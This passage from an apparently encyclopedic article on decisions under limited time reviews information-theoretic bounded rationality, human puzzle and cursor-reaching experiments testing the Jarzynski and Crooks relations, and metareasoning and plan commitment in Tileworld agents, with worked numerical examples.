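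The two descriptions agree for any single utility function but differ when the utilities change. In the example with 1,000 actions, a budget of 0.51 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and a 12.9% chance of taking the best action. If that action were worth 10, the same budget would correspond to $\beta = 0.5$ and the chance would still be 12.9%. An agent with $\beta$ fixed at 1 would instead aim for a 95.7% chance, and its average search would lengthen from 129 draws to 957. Grau Moya adopts fixed precision, partly because an agent with a fixed rate would have to know the utility function in advance to choose the right $\beta$.

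On either account, less time moves the policy towards the prior. Interruption mixes in choices from the prior at random, while lower precision reduces the effect of differences between actions without removing it, so a near miss remains more likely than a bad mistake.

For example, let eight actions be equally likely under the prior, with one worth 2, one worth 1 and six worth 0. An agent with $\beta = 2$ and plenty of time takes the best action 80% of the time. If interruptions make it choose from the prior in half of all trials, this probability falls to 46%, and it takes the second-best action 12% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ until the best action again has a probability of 46% gives the second-best action 17%. With enough data on people's mistakes, researchers could therefore distinguish interruptions from a lower $\beta$.

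### People solving puzzles against the clock

Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the version with lower precision on 30 people recruited online, in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. Participants had to choose black or white for each of three circles in the centre so that every patch matched the choice in at least one position. This is equivalent to the logic problem of finding values for three true-or-false variables that satisfy six conditions. Exactly one of the eight possible answers was right.

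Participants first practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of 10 seconds each. The 285 test trials lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised. Participants could change their answer until time ran out. They didn't know how long a trial would last until a signal came one second before the end, so they couldn't choose a quicker strategy in advance for the short trials. This fits a theory in which the agent doesn't know its own resources.

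Ortega and Stocker then fitted the equilibrium policy to the choices. For puzzle $x$, duration $r$ and answer $y$, the model is

$$Q(y\,|\,x,r) \propto P(y)\,e^{\beta(r)\,U_x(y)}$$

Precision may depend only on the time available, and utility only on the puzzle and the answer. The prior $P(y)$ is how often a person gave answer $y$ across all test trials.

The model fit the observed choices closely, with an average relative entropy of 0.0347 bits. Without the prior, the error rose to 0.0498 bits. Fitted precision increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of duration, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. Precision grew more slowly than in the two-option model that Ortega and Braun discuss, where $\beta$ is proportional to decision time.

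As time got shorter, people's choices shifted towards the answers they gave most often overall, mainly the solution to the most frequent puzzle and, to a lesser extent, the answers with all three circles the same colour. A model without a prior would instead predict that, at very low precision, people guess evenly among the eight answers. The shift is decent evidence that hurried people fall back on learned habits.

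The comparison of the two fits is less decisive than it looks, because the prior comes from the same choices that the model is meant to explain. The test would be stricter if the prior were measured separately, for example from people's answers when they have no time to look at the puzzle.

People also may not have been computing much. The unpractised puzzle was a colour-inverted version of the most frequent one, yet people didn't learn its solution, and their fitted utilities for it were comparatively flat. Ortega and Stocker think practice probably taught people visual features that identified the right answer. If so, the time limits interrupted recognition more than a search through the eight possibilities.

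The experiment also does not show how the fallback happens. Ortega and Stocker compared their model only with the one without a prior, not with a mixture of finished and interrupted searches. Each puzzle stayed the same throughout the trial, so the results apply to limited time in a fixed environment. Swapping the puzzle partway through a trial would show whether people start again or carry over the answer they were already considering.

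## People adapting their reach to a rotated cursor

*Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues, 2023) tested two relations from physics, the Jarzynski equality and the Crooks theorem, on people adapting to a changing environment. Grau-Moya and colleagues had already applied both relations to the lagging agent. In the experiment, ten people steered a cursor to a target. From trial to trial, a computer changed the angle between the hand's movement and the cursor's, so people could still be adjusted to an earlier angle when a new one began.

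### The Jarzynski equality

The lagging agent picks an action, gains or loses utility when the environment changes, and then adapts. Let $x = (x_0,\dots,x_N)$ be its path of actions and $U(x)$ the total utility it gains from the changes along that path. The *Jarzynski equality* ties an average over all possible paths to the free energy difference:

$$\bigl\langle e^{\beta U(x)}\bigr\rangle = e^{\beta\Delta F}$$

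For a single change, this only restates the definition of $\Delta F$. In the example with two equally likely actions whose utilities change by −2 and 5, the average at $\beta = 1$ equals the normalising sum, $Z \approx 74.27$.

The equality is more surprising when the change comes in several steps, because the agent doesn't have to finish adapting between them. Take two changes, $\Delta U_1$ and $\Delta U_2$. The agent draws $x_0$ from $p_0$ and later moves to $x_1$ with probability $M(x_1\,|\,x_0)$. Write $p_1$ for the equilibrium policy after the first change, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the normalising sums of the two steps. Then

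$$\begin{aligned}
\bigl\langle e^{\beta U}\bigr\rangle &= \sum_{x_0,x_1} p_0(x_0)\,e^{\beta\Delta U_1(x_0)}\,M(x_1\,|\,x_0)\,e^{\beta\Delta U_2(x_1)} \\
&= Z_1\sum_{x_1}\Bigl[\sum_{x_0}p_1(x_0)\,M(x_1\,|\,x_0)\Bigr]e^{\beta\Delta U_2(x_1)} \\
&= Z_1\sum_{x_1}p_1(x_1)\,e^{\beta\Delta U_2(x_1)} = Z_1Z_2 = e^{\beta\Delta F}
\end{aligned}$$

The third line needs only one property of $M$. If the agent already follows $p_1$, it must still follow $p_1$ after the move.

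The equality therefore doesn't depend on how quickly the agent adapts. When the same change comes in four steps, an agent that rarely switches gains about 1.5 on average, and one that adapts fully after each step gains 3.81, but the exponential average is 74.27 for both. An experimenter can use the equality to check whether an agent's moves respect the equilibrium policies, but not to measure how quickly the agent adapts.

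The equality also implies that the agent can't gain more than $\Delta F$ on average. The exponential function curves upwards, so $\langle e^{\beta U}\rangle$ is at least $e^{\beta\langle U\rangle}$, and therefore $\langle U\rangle \le \Delta F$. This bound is the decision-maker's counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics.

### The Crooks theorem

The *Crooks theorem* concerns individual paths. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a path, and $p^\dagger(x)$ the probability of the same actions in reverse order when the environments also come in reverse order. Then

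$$\frac{p(x)}{p^\dagger(x)} = e^{\beta U_{\text{diss}}(x)}, \qquad U_{\text{diss}}(x) = \Delta F - U(x)$$

The more utility the agent dissipates along a path, the likelier that path is forwards than backwards.

In the two-action example with a sudden change, the free energy difference $\Delta F$ is 4.31. An agent that starts with $a$ loses 2, so it dissipates $4.31 + 2 = 6.31$, and its path is $e^{6.31} \approx 549$ times as likely forwards as backwards. If it starts with $b$, it gains 5, so its dissipated utility is $4.31 - 5 = -0.69$, and its path is half as likely forwards as backwards. A single path can gain more than $\Delta F$, but the dissipated utility averages 2.81 over the two starts, which is the lagging agent's loss.

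### Conditions for the two relations

Both relations require the agent to start in equilibrium and to have *Markov* dynamics, meaning that its next action depends only on its current action and the present environment.

Hack, Gottwald and Braun (2022), in *Jarzyski's Equality and Crooks' Fluctuation Theorem for General Markov Chains*, proved that the Jarzynski equality holds under weaker conditions than earlier work on decision-makers had assumed, and without detailed balance. Every action must have some probability at the start, the agent must be able to get from any action to any other eventually, and its moves in each environment must leave that environment's equilibrium policy unchanged. The theorem allows any starting policy that gives every action some probability, but only because it derives the starting utilities from that policy. In an experiment, though, the researchers choose the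 utility function first, so the participants' starting behaviour has to match it.

Unlike the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks theorem requires detailed balance, which means that in equilibrium the agent moves from any action to another as often as it moves back. For example, an agent might always cycle through three equally good actions in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. Its moves leave the uniform policy unchanged, so the Jarzynski equality holds. But the agent never follows the reverse order, $c$, $b$, $a$, so the Crooks theorem fails.

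Hack, Gottwald and Braun found that the Crooks theorem also requires the first step to leave the environment unchanged if the utility gained is defined the same way in both directions. The following numbers fit the three-action example they use to prove this. An agent with $\beta = 1$ starts in equilibrium and picks $A$, $B$ and $C$ with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The utilities of $B$ and $C$ then swap at once, and the agent makes one move. It gains 0 with probability 0.5, gains 0.41 with probability 0.2 and loses 0.41 with probability 0.3. The Jarzynski equality holds, since $0.5 + 0.2\times 1.5 + 0.3/1.5 = 1$ and $\Delta F = 0$. In the reversed process, however, the agent starts in equilibrium for the swapped utilities and makes its only move under them, so it never gains or loses utility. The probabilities then contradict the Crooks theorem for every possible gain. The theorem holds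 if the agent makes one move before the swap, which an experimenter can arrange by starting with a few unchanged trials.

### Versions for an agent that deliberates

Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved both relations for agents that compute before they act, with net utility, which subtracts the cost of computation, in place of $U(x)$. When every choice starts from the same prior $p_0$, this version of the Jarzynski equality holds for almost any behaviour. For one choice from a policy $\tilde p$,

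$$\bigl\langle e^{\beta U_{\text{net}}}\bigr\rangle = \sum_x \tilde p(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x)}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{\tilde p(x)} = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\Delta U(x)} = Z$$

The agent's own policy cancels out as long as $\tilde p$ gives some probability to every action that the prior allows. In the two-action example, an agent that chooses badly, picking $a$ 90% of the time, still has an exponential average of $0.9\times 0.075 + 0.1\times 742.1 \approx 74.27$. The corresponding Crooks relation, $\tilde p(x)/p_1(x) = e^{\beta U_{\text{diss}}(x)}$, follows from the formula for the equilibrium policy in the same way.

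So neither relation can test how an agent computes. Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated the choice among eight lights and showed that the average converges to $e^{\beta\Delta F}$ as trials accumulate, but it would converge to the same value for any other search procedure that could end on any of the lights.

If each choice's policy becomes the prior for the next, the equality has some content, although the policy for the last choice still cancels. The proof assumes detailed balance but uses only the weaker property that each equilibrium policy stays unchanged. The lagging agent's relations are easier to test because $U(x)$ depends only on the actions and the utilities, not on the agent's choice probabilities.

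### Hysteresis

When an agent lags, its behaviour in a given environment depends on the environments that came before. If a cursor's rotation rises gradually from 0° to 20°, a person adjusting to it will typically be correcting for less than 10° when the rotation reaches 10°. When the rotation falls back to 10°, the same person will be correcting for more than 10°. This dependence on direction is called *hysteresis*, and it also occurs in magnets and elastic bands.

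Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated a learner whose best action, $\mu$, changed from 0 to 1 during 80 trials. The utility of an action $x$ was $-(x-\mu)^2$. In each trial, the learner considered a random adjustment to its action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and accepted or rejected it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule with $\beta = 22.5$.

When $\mu$ jumped in a single step at trial 40, the learner needed a few dozen trials to catch up, and its forward path differed considerably from a typical path under the reversed schedule. When the same change came in 23 steps, the forward and reversed paths were more alike and the learner dissipated less.

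According to the formulas, the sudden jump dissipates 1 unit of utility on average. By the Crooks theorem, a path with that loss is $e^{22.5}$, or about six billion, times as likely forwards as backwards. With 23 steps and full adaptation after each, the average loss would be about 0.04. The simulated learner lost more because it had only partly adapted when the next step came.

### The reaching task

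Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues (2022) describe the method in detail in the preprint of the same title. Participants held the handle of a robotic arm underneath a screen that hid their hand. The screen showed a cursor and a target 15 cm straight ahead of the starting point. The target turned green if the cursor reached it, with an allowed error of 2°, and red if not. In most trials the computer rotated the cursor's path around the starting point, so participants had to aim to one side to hit the target. The researchers recorded the direction of the hand when it was 12 cm from the start.

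Each participant first made 100 reaches without rotation, followed by 20 cycles of 66 trials. A cycle had four parts:

1. The forward schedule of 25 trials. The rotation rose from 0° to 20° in steps of 5°, stayed at 20° for five trials, fell to −20°, stayed there for five trials and returned to 0°.
2. Eight trials without rotation.
3. The same 25 rotations in reverse order.
4. Eight more trials without rotation.

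The rotation stayed the same within a trial, so the fixed-environment assumption held for each reach. It changed between trials, whether or not the participant had finished adapting.

Hack and colleagues assumed that a reach in direction $x$ in trial $n$ has the loss

$$E_n(x) = 1 - e^{-(x-\theta_n-b)^2}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the rotation and $b$ is a constant bias that allows for things like posture. Loss is negative utility. They chose this shape because earlier research on pointing had found that people's losses grow roughly with the square of small errors and level off for large ones.

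With angles in degrees, this loss levels off quickly, reaching 0.63 for an error of 1° and 0.98 for 2°, so an error of 3° is practically as bad as one of 20°. The equilibrium policy therefore has a narrow peak on top of a flat background, and the probability in the background depends on how wide a range of directions the researchers allow. They set this range for each participant from the largest deviation in that person's data. For example, with $\beta = 4$ and a range of 20° to either side, a fully adapted person would miss the target in about 39% of trials.

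Hack and colleagues estimated both parameters from the 100 reaches before the first rotation. The bias was the average direction of those reaches. For the precision, they tried values from 0.25 to 5 in steps of 0.25 and kept the one that made the observed directions most probable. They don't list the individual results, but say that biases near zero and precisions of 3 to 4 were closest to the fitted ones.

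### What the driving error counts

The quantity they tested is the *driving error*, the total loss that the changes in rotation add while the participant's direction stays the same:

$$w = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\bigl[E_{n+1}(x_n) - E_n(x_n)\bigr]$$

This is the lagging agent's utility gain with the sign reversed. Each schedule begins and ends without rotation, so $\Delta F = 0$ and the average driving error is the average dissipated utility. The two relations become

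$$\bigl\langle e^{-\beta w}\bigr\rangle = 1, \qquad \frac{\rho_F(w)}{\rho_B(-w)} = e^{\beta w}$$

where $\rho_F$ and $\rho_B$ are the probability densities of the driving error under the forward and the reversed schedule. The second formula groups together all paths with the same driving error, because 20 cycles are far too few to estimate the probabilities of whole paths.

Because the loss is so narrow and the rotation moves by 5° at a time, the driving error rises by about 1 whenever the rotation moves away from a hand that was on target, and falls by about 1 whenever the rotation moves onto the direction the hand was already pointing. If the hand is more than a few degrees from both the old and the new angle, the change adds almost nothing. A participant trailing the rotation by 10° therefore accumulates little driving error, despite missing every time.

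A test of the equality can still detect someone who ignores the rotation. Suppose half of this person's reaches go straight ahead and the other half go far from every angle the rotation requires. The person's driving errors average zero, but at $\beta = 4$ the average of $e^{-\beta w}$ is about 200 instead of 1, because of the cycles in which $w$ is negative.

### The results for each participant

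Seven participants compensated, on average, for at least half of the rotation, and three did not. Hack's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, identifies the three as participants 8, 9 and 10. As expected, the average direction showed hysteresis. While the rotation rose from zero, the average direction was lower on the forward schedule than at the same rotation on the reversed schedule. It was higher while the rotation fell from 20° to −20°, and lower again as the rotation returned to zero.

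The Jarzynski equality predicts that the average of $e^{-\beta w}$ is 1. To test this, Hack and colleagues computed the average over each participant's 20 forward cycles. They obtained a confidence interval by resampling those 20 values with replacement 1,000 times.

| Participant | Adapted by at least half | Confidence interval | Includes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.03 to 48.59 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 0.03 to 137.58 | Yes |
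| 3 | Yes | 0.01 to 3.63 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 0.49 to 63.48 | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | 0.46 to 1.37 | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | 0.04 to 3.75 | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | 0.01 to 0.50 | No |
| 8 | No | 1.98 to 518,130.21 | No |
| 9 | No | 0.76 to 77.24 | Yes |
| 10 | No | 0.26 to 48,758.33 | Yes |

Eight of the ten intervals include 1, which Hack and colleagues accurately report as a majority in their results. But in their discussion they describe the average as "statistically compatible with unity for these participants", meaning those who adapted. This is wrong for participant 7, who adapted and whose interval ends at 0.50.

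Only participant 5 provides a reasonably precise test. Every other interval that includes 1 spans a factor of about 90 or more, and participant 10's spans a factor of nearly 200,000. An interval from 0.03 to 137.58 would be compatible with almost any theory of how people adapt. The test also barely separates participants who adapted from those who didn't, since the relation passes for six of the seven who adapted and two of the three who didn't.

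The intervals are wide because a few rare cycles dominate an exponential average. At $\beta = 4$, one cycle with a driving error of −3 adds about 8,100 to the average of 20 cycles, while a cycle with a driving error of 3 adds almost nothing. If none of the 20 cycles has a strongly negative driving error, the average is too low, and redrawing the same 20 values can't add such a cycle. This may have happened with participant 7, so the interval isn't strong evidence against the equality either.

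To check what 20 cycles can show, Hack and colleagues simulated a Metropolis-Hastings learner on the same schedule and obtained a 99% confidence interval of 0.48 to 1.64. But they gave this learner a precision of 1, and rare cycles matter much less at that precision than at the participants' typical values of 3 to 4.

Participants 1, 2 and 3 co-wrote the paper and presumably knew the schedule, but the theory assumes the agent can't foresee the changes. Without these three participants, five of the seven remaining intervals include 1.

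### The test of the Crooks theorem

To test the Crooks theorem, they estimated the two densities by placing a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 on each of the 20 driving errors in either direction and averaging the curves. They plotted the logarithm of the densities' ratio against the driving error, with 99% confidence bands, and compared it with the straight line predicted by the theory. The plotted curves followed the trend of the line and stayed within or close to the bands "in broad regions for several participants".

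Here too, the sample is small relative to the ratios the theorem predicts. The reversed schedule is the forward one with left and right exchanged, so for someone who responds to both sides alike, $\rho_F$ and $\rho_B$ are the same, and the theorem compares the chance of a driving error $w$ with the chance of $-w$. At $\beta = 4$, a driving error of 1 should be 55 times as likely as −1, and a driving error of 2 about 3,000 times as likely as −2. Each participant completed 40 schedules in total, so over much of the plotted range from −4 to 4, the height of the curve must come from the tails of the bell curves and not from observed cycles.

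Their robustness analysis suggests that the line and the observed curve have different slopes. They gave all participants the same bias and precision $\beta$ and measured the average gap between the line and the curve. With biases between −3° and 3°, the gap was 0.3 to 0.5 at $\beta = 1$. With no bias, it was 5.0 at $\beta = 4$ and 2.4 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the line is almost flat. The assumed precision changes the line but not the driving errors, so we can use these gaps to estimate the slope of the observed curve. For biases within 1° of zero, the logarithm of the ratio rose by roughly 1 to 1.6 per unit of driving error, whereas a precision of 4 requires a rise of 4.

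Hack and colleagues consider the gaps near the fitted parameters still small and conclude that the theorem holds for a broad range of plausible values. Smoothing with bell curves probably explains part of the mismatch, because it makes the two densities more alike. If the driving error were normally distributed with a mean of 1 and obeyed the theorem exactly at $\beta = 4$, smoothing of this width would reduce the slope from 4 to about 2. Even so, the precision that best describes people's unrotated reaches differs from the one that best describes their lag.

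### How much the controls rule out

In one control analysis, Hack and colleagues replaced the loss with an inverted "Mexican hat", which makes the target the worst place to point. Only participants 8 and 9 then had intervals that included 1, and the observed curves no longer followed the predicted line. As the researchers shifted the mix of the two loss functions from the Mexican hat alone to the original loss alone, the average gap between curve and line shrank steadily from 11.7 to 5.0.

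The other control kept the loss but replaced each participant's sequence of directions with random draws from the same directions. Over 1,000 repetitions, an average of 2.33 participants had intervals that included 1, compared with eight for the real sequences.

The second control, which scrambles the order of the reaches, is more useful because it shows that the result depends on that order and that the test can fail despite its wide intervals. But scrambling removes all adaptation, and the average directions already show that most participants adapted. The other control, the Mexican hat, represents people who try to miss. Neither control resembles a serious alternative model, such as a learner that corrects a fixed share of each error but violates detailed balance, or one that remembers the schedule.

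Participants may have remembered the schedule, because they went through it 20 times in each direction. Someone who had learned that the rotation falls after five trials at 20° could adjust their aim before it fell. Their next reach would then depend on more than the last one, which would break the Markov condition. Hack and colleagues argue that most models of simple error correction are Markovian, but acknowledge that people can also learn how to learn in more complex tasks.

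To check that participants started each schedule in equilibrium, they compared reaches in the unrotated trials between schedules with the policy they had fitted before the first rotation. They left out the first two trials of each unrotated stretch to avoid large after-effects, and found the remaining reaches approximately consistent with that policy. They left open whether human adaptation satisfies detailed balance. The Jarzynski results don't test this, because the equality doesn't require detailed balance.

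In the formula for the driving error, the direction $x_n$ must already reflect one step of adaptation to the rotation in trial $n$. Participants could see the cursor while they moved, and the researchers recorded the direction 12 cm into the 15 cm reach, so people may have corrected part of the error by then. To the extent that they didn't, $x_n$ reflects the rotation of the previous trial, and the predicted average of 1 no longer follows. Showing the cursor only at the end of the reach would rule out such corrections, and the researchers could then pair each direction with the rotation that the participant had last seen.

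## Planning agents in Tileworld

In the reaching task, the rotation stayed fixed while a person chose a direction. Since around 1990, researchers in artificial intelligence have been building agents for environments that may not stay fixed. As Schut and Wooldridge explain in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2002), a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig calls an environment *static* if it can't change while the agent deliberates, and *dynamic* if it can. The fixed-environment assumption always holds in a static environment. For dynamic environments, researchers in this older line of work ask when more thinking is worth the delay.

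### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, treat a computation as an action with a value of its own. At any moment the agent has a default action $\alpha$, the best it has found so far. It can take this action now, or it can first carry out a computation $S$ and then take the action $\alpha_S$ that looks best afterwards. The *value of computation* is the difference:

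$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S \text{ after } S) - U(\alpha \text{ now})$$

The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest expected value until no computation has a positive expected value. Then it takes its default action.

To make this easier to calculate, Russell and Wefald separate the quality of an action from the damage done by delay. Let $U_I$ be the utility an action would have if the agent took it immediately, and let $TC(|S|)$ be the cost of a delay as long as the computation. Then

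$$V(S) = \bigl[U_I(\alpha_S) - U_I(\alpha)\bigr] - TC(|S|)$$

Unlike the relative entropy in the information-theoretic theory, this cost depends directly on a duration.

The agent doesn't know in advance what a computation will reveal, so it works with averages. Suppose the default action is worth 5, and an alternative is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7. If a computation reveals the alternative's value, the agent gets 5 or 7 with equal probability, an average of 6. This is an improvement of 1, so the computation is worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 1. If the alternative could be worth at most 4.9, the computation would be worthless at any speed, because no result could change the choice.

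Looking ahead over every possible series of computations would take far too long, so Russell and Wefald evaluate each computational step as if the agent had to act right after it. This can make the agent stop computing too early. Suppose the default action is worth 6 and the alternative's value is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5. One step reveals one part. Even if that part is 3.5, the alternative's estimated value rises only to 5.5, so the agent never judges a single step worth taking. Two steps would reveal an alternative worth 7 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25. If each step reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05, the agent should deliberate, but under this rule it acts immediately.

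### When delay hurts some actions more than others

In general, the loss from delay depends on which action the agent delays. Subtracting a separate time cost, however, lowers the utility of every action by the same amount. Schut and Wooldridge point out that this approach requires the best action to remain the best throughout the computation.

Their example is a chief executive who is considering closing factories and could first run a week-long simulation. If the company loses the same amount of money that week whatever she decides later, the time cost describes her situation correctly. But if a buyer for one of the factories withdraws during the week, the delay has harmed only one option.

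A small model made for this reference shows how much the separation can matter. An agent works on a plan whose value after thinking for time $t$ is $1-e^{-t}$, so it improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Meanwhile the world invalidates the plan at a constant rate $h$, and an invalid plan is worth nothing. The plan is still valid at time $t$ with probability $e^{-ht}$, so its expected value is

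$$V(t) = e^{-ht}\bigl(1-e^{-t}\bigr)$$

Thinking a moment longer improves a valid plan at the rate $e^{-t}$ and loses value at the rate $h(1-e^{-t})$. The agent should stop when these are equal, which gives

$$t^* = \ln\frac{1+h}{h}, \qquad V(t^*) = \frac{1}{1+h}\left(\frac{h}{1+h}\right)^{h}$$

| Rate of invalidation $h$ | Best thinking time | Value of the plan if valid | Chance it is still valid | Expected value |
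|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 79% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 58% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 39% | 0.04 |

An agent that ignored $h$ and always thought until its plan was 99% as good as possible would get a tolerable 0.62 at $h=0.1$ but only 0.01 at $h=1$.

The risk of invalidation can be approximated by a separate penalty on time. A finished plan worth 1 loses value at an expected rate of $h$, so suppose the penalty is $h$ per unit of time and the agent maximises $1-e^{-t}-ht$. The best stopping time is then $\ln(1/h)$. At $h=0.1$ this is 2.30, and an agent that stopped there would lose less than a thousandth of the expected value. At $h=0.5$ it would get 0.35 when it could have had 0.38. At $h=1$ the best stopping time is zero, so the agent would do no planning and get nothing, although 0.25 was available.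 The penalty is too high early on because $h$ is the rate of loss for a complete plan, which the agent doesn't have yet. A penalty of $h/(1+h)$ would give the right stopping time, but finding that number requires solving the original problem.

A change in the environment can also invalidate a plan after the thinking ends. If carrying out the plan takes a further time $d$, and an invalidation during that time also makes it worthless, the expected value shrinks by the factor $e^{-hd}$, but the best thinking time stays the same. With $h=0.1$ and $d=5$, the expected value falls from 0.72 to 0.43, and the agent can recover some of the loss only by checking the plan along the way.

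### The best program for a machine and its deadlines

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) calls an agent *calculatively rational* if it eventually returns the choice that was rational when it started thinking. Such a chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. In a changing world, an agent that reads utilities only at the start and computes an equilibrium policy for them has the same weakness, even with infinite precision.

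Metalevel rationality doesn't solve this, because choosing the best computation takes time too. Russell and Subramanian instead move the optimisation from the agent to its designer. A designer can't choose an agent's actions or computations directly, only the program that generates them. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well as any other that its machine could run in the same environment:

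$$l^* = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} U\bigl(\text{effects}(f_l, E)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $f_l$ is the behaviour that program $l$ produces on it, and "effects" stands for the sequence of states that this behaviour leads to in environment $E$. The behaviour specifies an action at every instant, which may be to do nothing while the program is still computing, but the environment still moves to its next state. A slow program therefore scores badly because of what happens while it computes, so the formula needs no separate penalty for time.

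Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail-sorting facility. As an invented example of how the best program depends on the deadlines, suppose 40% of letters stay within the sorter's reach for 1 second, 10% for 3 seconds and 50% for 4 seconds. A quick reading method takes 1 second and is right 80% of the time, and a careful one takes 3 seconds and is right 95% of the time. A program that uses only the quick method sorts 80% of letters correctly. One that uses only the careful method sorts 57% correctly, because 40% of letters are gone before it finishes. The best of the simple programs runs the quick method, then the careful one, and replaces the first answer if the second is ready in time. It sorts 87.5% correctly. On a machine three times as fast, the careful method alone is better, at 95%.

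This definition covers environments that change during the computation, but the designer must know the environment well enough to compare programs in it. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program has this property if, on large enough problems, it would match the best program when given a machine faster by some constant factor. They construct programs that keep this property under any time constraints, which is useful when the time available isn't known in advance.

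### A grid where holes appear and vanish

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated robot and a small world, built to study how planners cope with change in practice. Tileworld is a grid like a chessboard, with tiles, obstacles and holes. The robot scores points by bringing tiles to holes and filling them. Holes appear and vanish at rates the experimenter sets, even while the robot plans. Pollack and Ringuette expected the right way to manage thinking to depend largely on the environment, so they made both the robot and the grid adjustable.

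When the grid changes, a robot on its way to a hole can keep its plan, which saves thinking time, or look again in case its hole has vanished or a better one has opened up. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this choice in a simplified Tileworld. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how readily the agent reconsidered. Their agents ranged from *bold* ones, which don't reconsider until they have carried out their whole plan, to *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that committing to a plan can be an effective strategy, even though a committed agent sometimes misses a better option.

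*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) repeated the comparison in a richer version of the grid, because the original gave an agent little to think about. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned a higher score. The agent also burned fuel, faster when it carried more tiles, and had to refill at a station. The agents *filtered* their options, ignoring any that conflicted with the current plan unless they looked important enough to override it.

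The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran every combination 51 times. Each run lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one square. Effectiveness was the agent's score on a normalised scale. Pollack then compared the most committed agent with the least committed one:

| Rate of change | $t$ statistic | Significance |
|---|---|---|
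| 1 | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 50 | 2.26 | p < 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

The committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, by at most about 0.1, but the difference was not significant at the slowest or fastest rate. In the slowest world, scores varied a lot from run to run, and an agent sometimes completed every task whatever its strategy. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task. Making a very committed agent more committed, or a very uncommitted agent less committed, also made no difference to its performance.

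Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that grow with the rate of change. When the world changes faster, the agent has more options and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good option it ignores is a bigger loss. This explanation seems right for the middle of the range. At the fastest rates, the low scores alone could account for much of the fall, since the scores of two agents can't differ much when both are close to zero.

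### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In these experiments the researcher fixed the degree of commitment before the run. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge (2001) used the value of computation to let the agent set it during the run. They simplified Tileworld further by removing the tiles, so the agent scores just by reaching a hole. Its only computation is to pick the nearest hole and plan a route there, which takes 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps depending on the experiment.

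The grid measured 20 by 20. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. *Dynamism* is the speed of this clock relative to the agent's, and it ranged from 1 to 80. The average hole lasted 600 ticks, or about 60 of the agent's steps at a dynamism of 10, about 21 at 28, and 7.5 at 80. Two random squares are about nine moves apart, so at a dynamism of 80 the average hole vanishes before the agent could travel that far, even if it spent no time planning.

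Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score possible in principle. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. Their explanation is that sticking to a plan is better when little is likely to change. This explains the cautious agent's lead in fast worlds but doesn't really explain the bold agent's lead in slow ones, since reconsidering without delay shouldn't harm an agent that chooses well. A more likely cause is the rule of always heading for the nearest hole, which can make an agent abandon a hole it has almost reached, or that choosing takes some time or effort not counted in the planning time.

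Once planning takes time, the cautious agent suffers badly, because it plans again before every move. The arithmetic for a journey of nine moves is simple:

| Planning time | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 steps | 9 steps |
| 1 | 10 steps | 18 steps |
| 2 | 11 steps | 27 steps |
| 4 | 13 steps | 45 steps |

At a dynamism of 28 and a planning time of 4, the cautious agent would need more than twice the average lifetime of a hole to make this journey. Planning time probably also explains why Pollack's committed agent kept its lead in fast worlds, while Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent lost its lead when planning took no time. Pollack's agents had to spend time on reasoning, so caution always slowed them down.

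The *adaptive* agent of Schut and Wooldridge compares the distance to its current target with an estimate of how near a new hole might be. It keeps going if

$$\text{distance to target} \le \frac{\text{average distance to a square}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last chose}}$$

and otherwise reconsiders. For instance, if its target is 8 moves away and the average distance is 10, it continues when it expects one new hole and reconsiders when it expects two. It doesn't know where or when holes appear, only how often on average.

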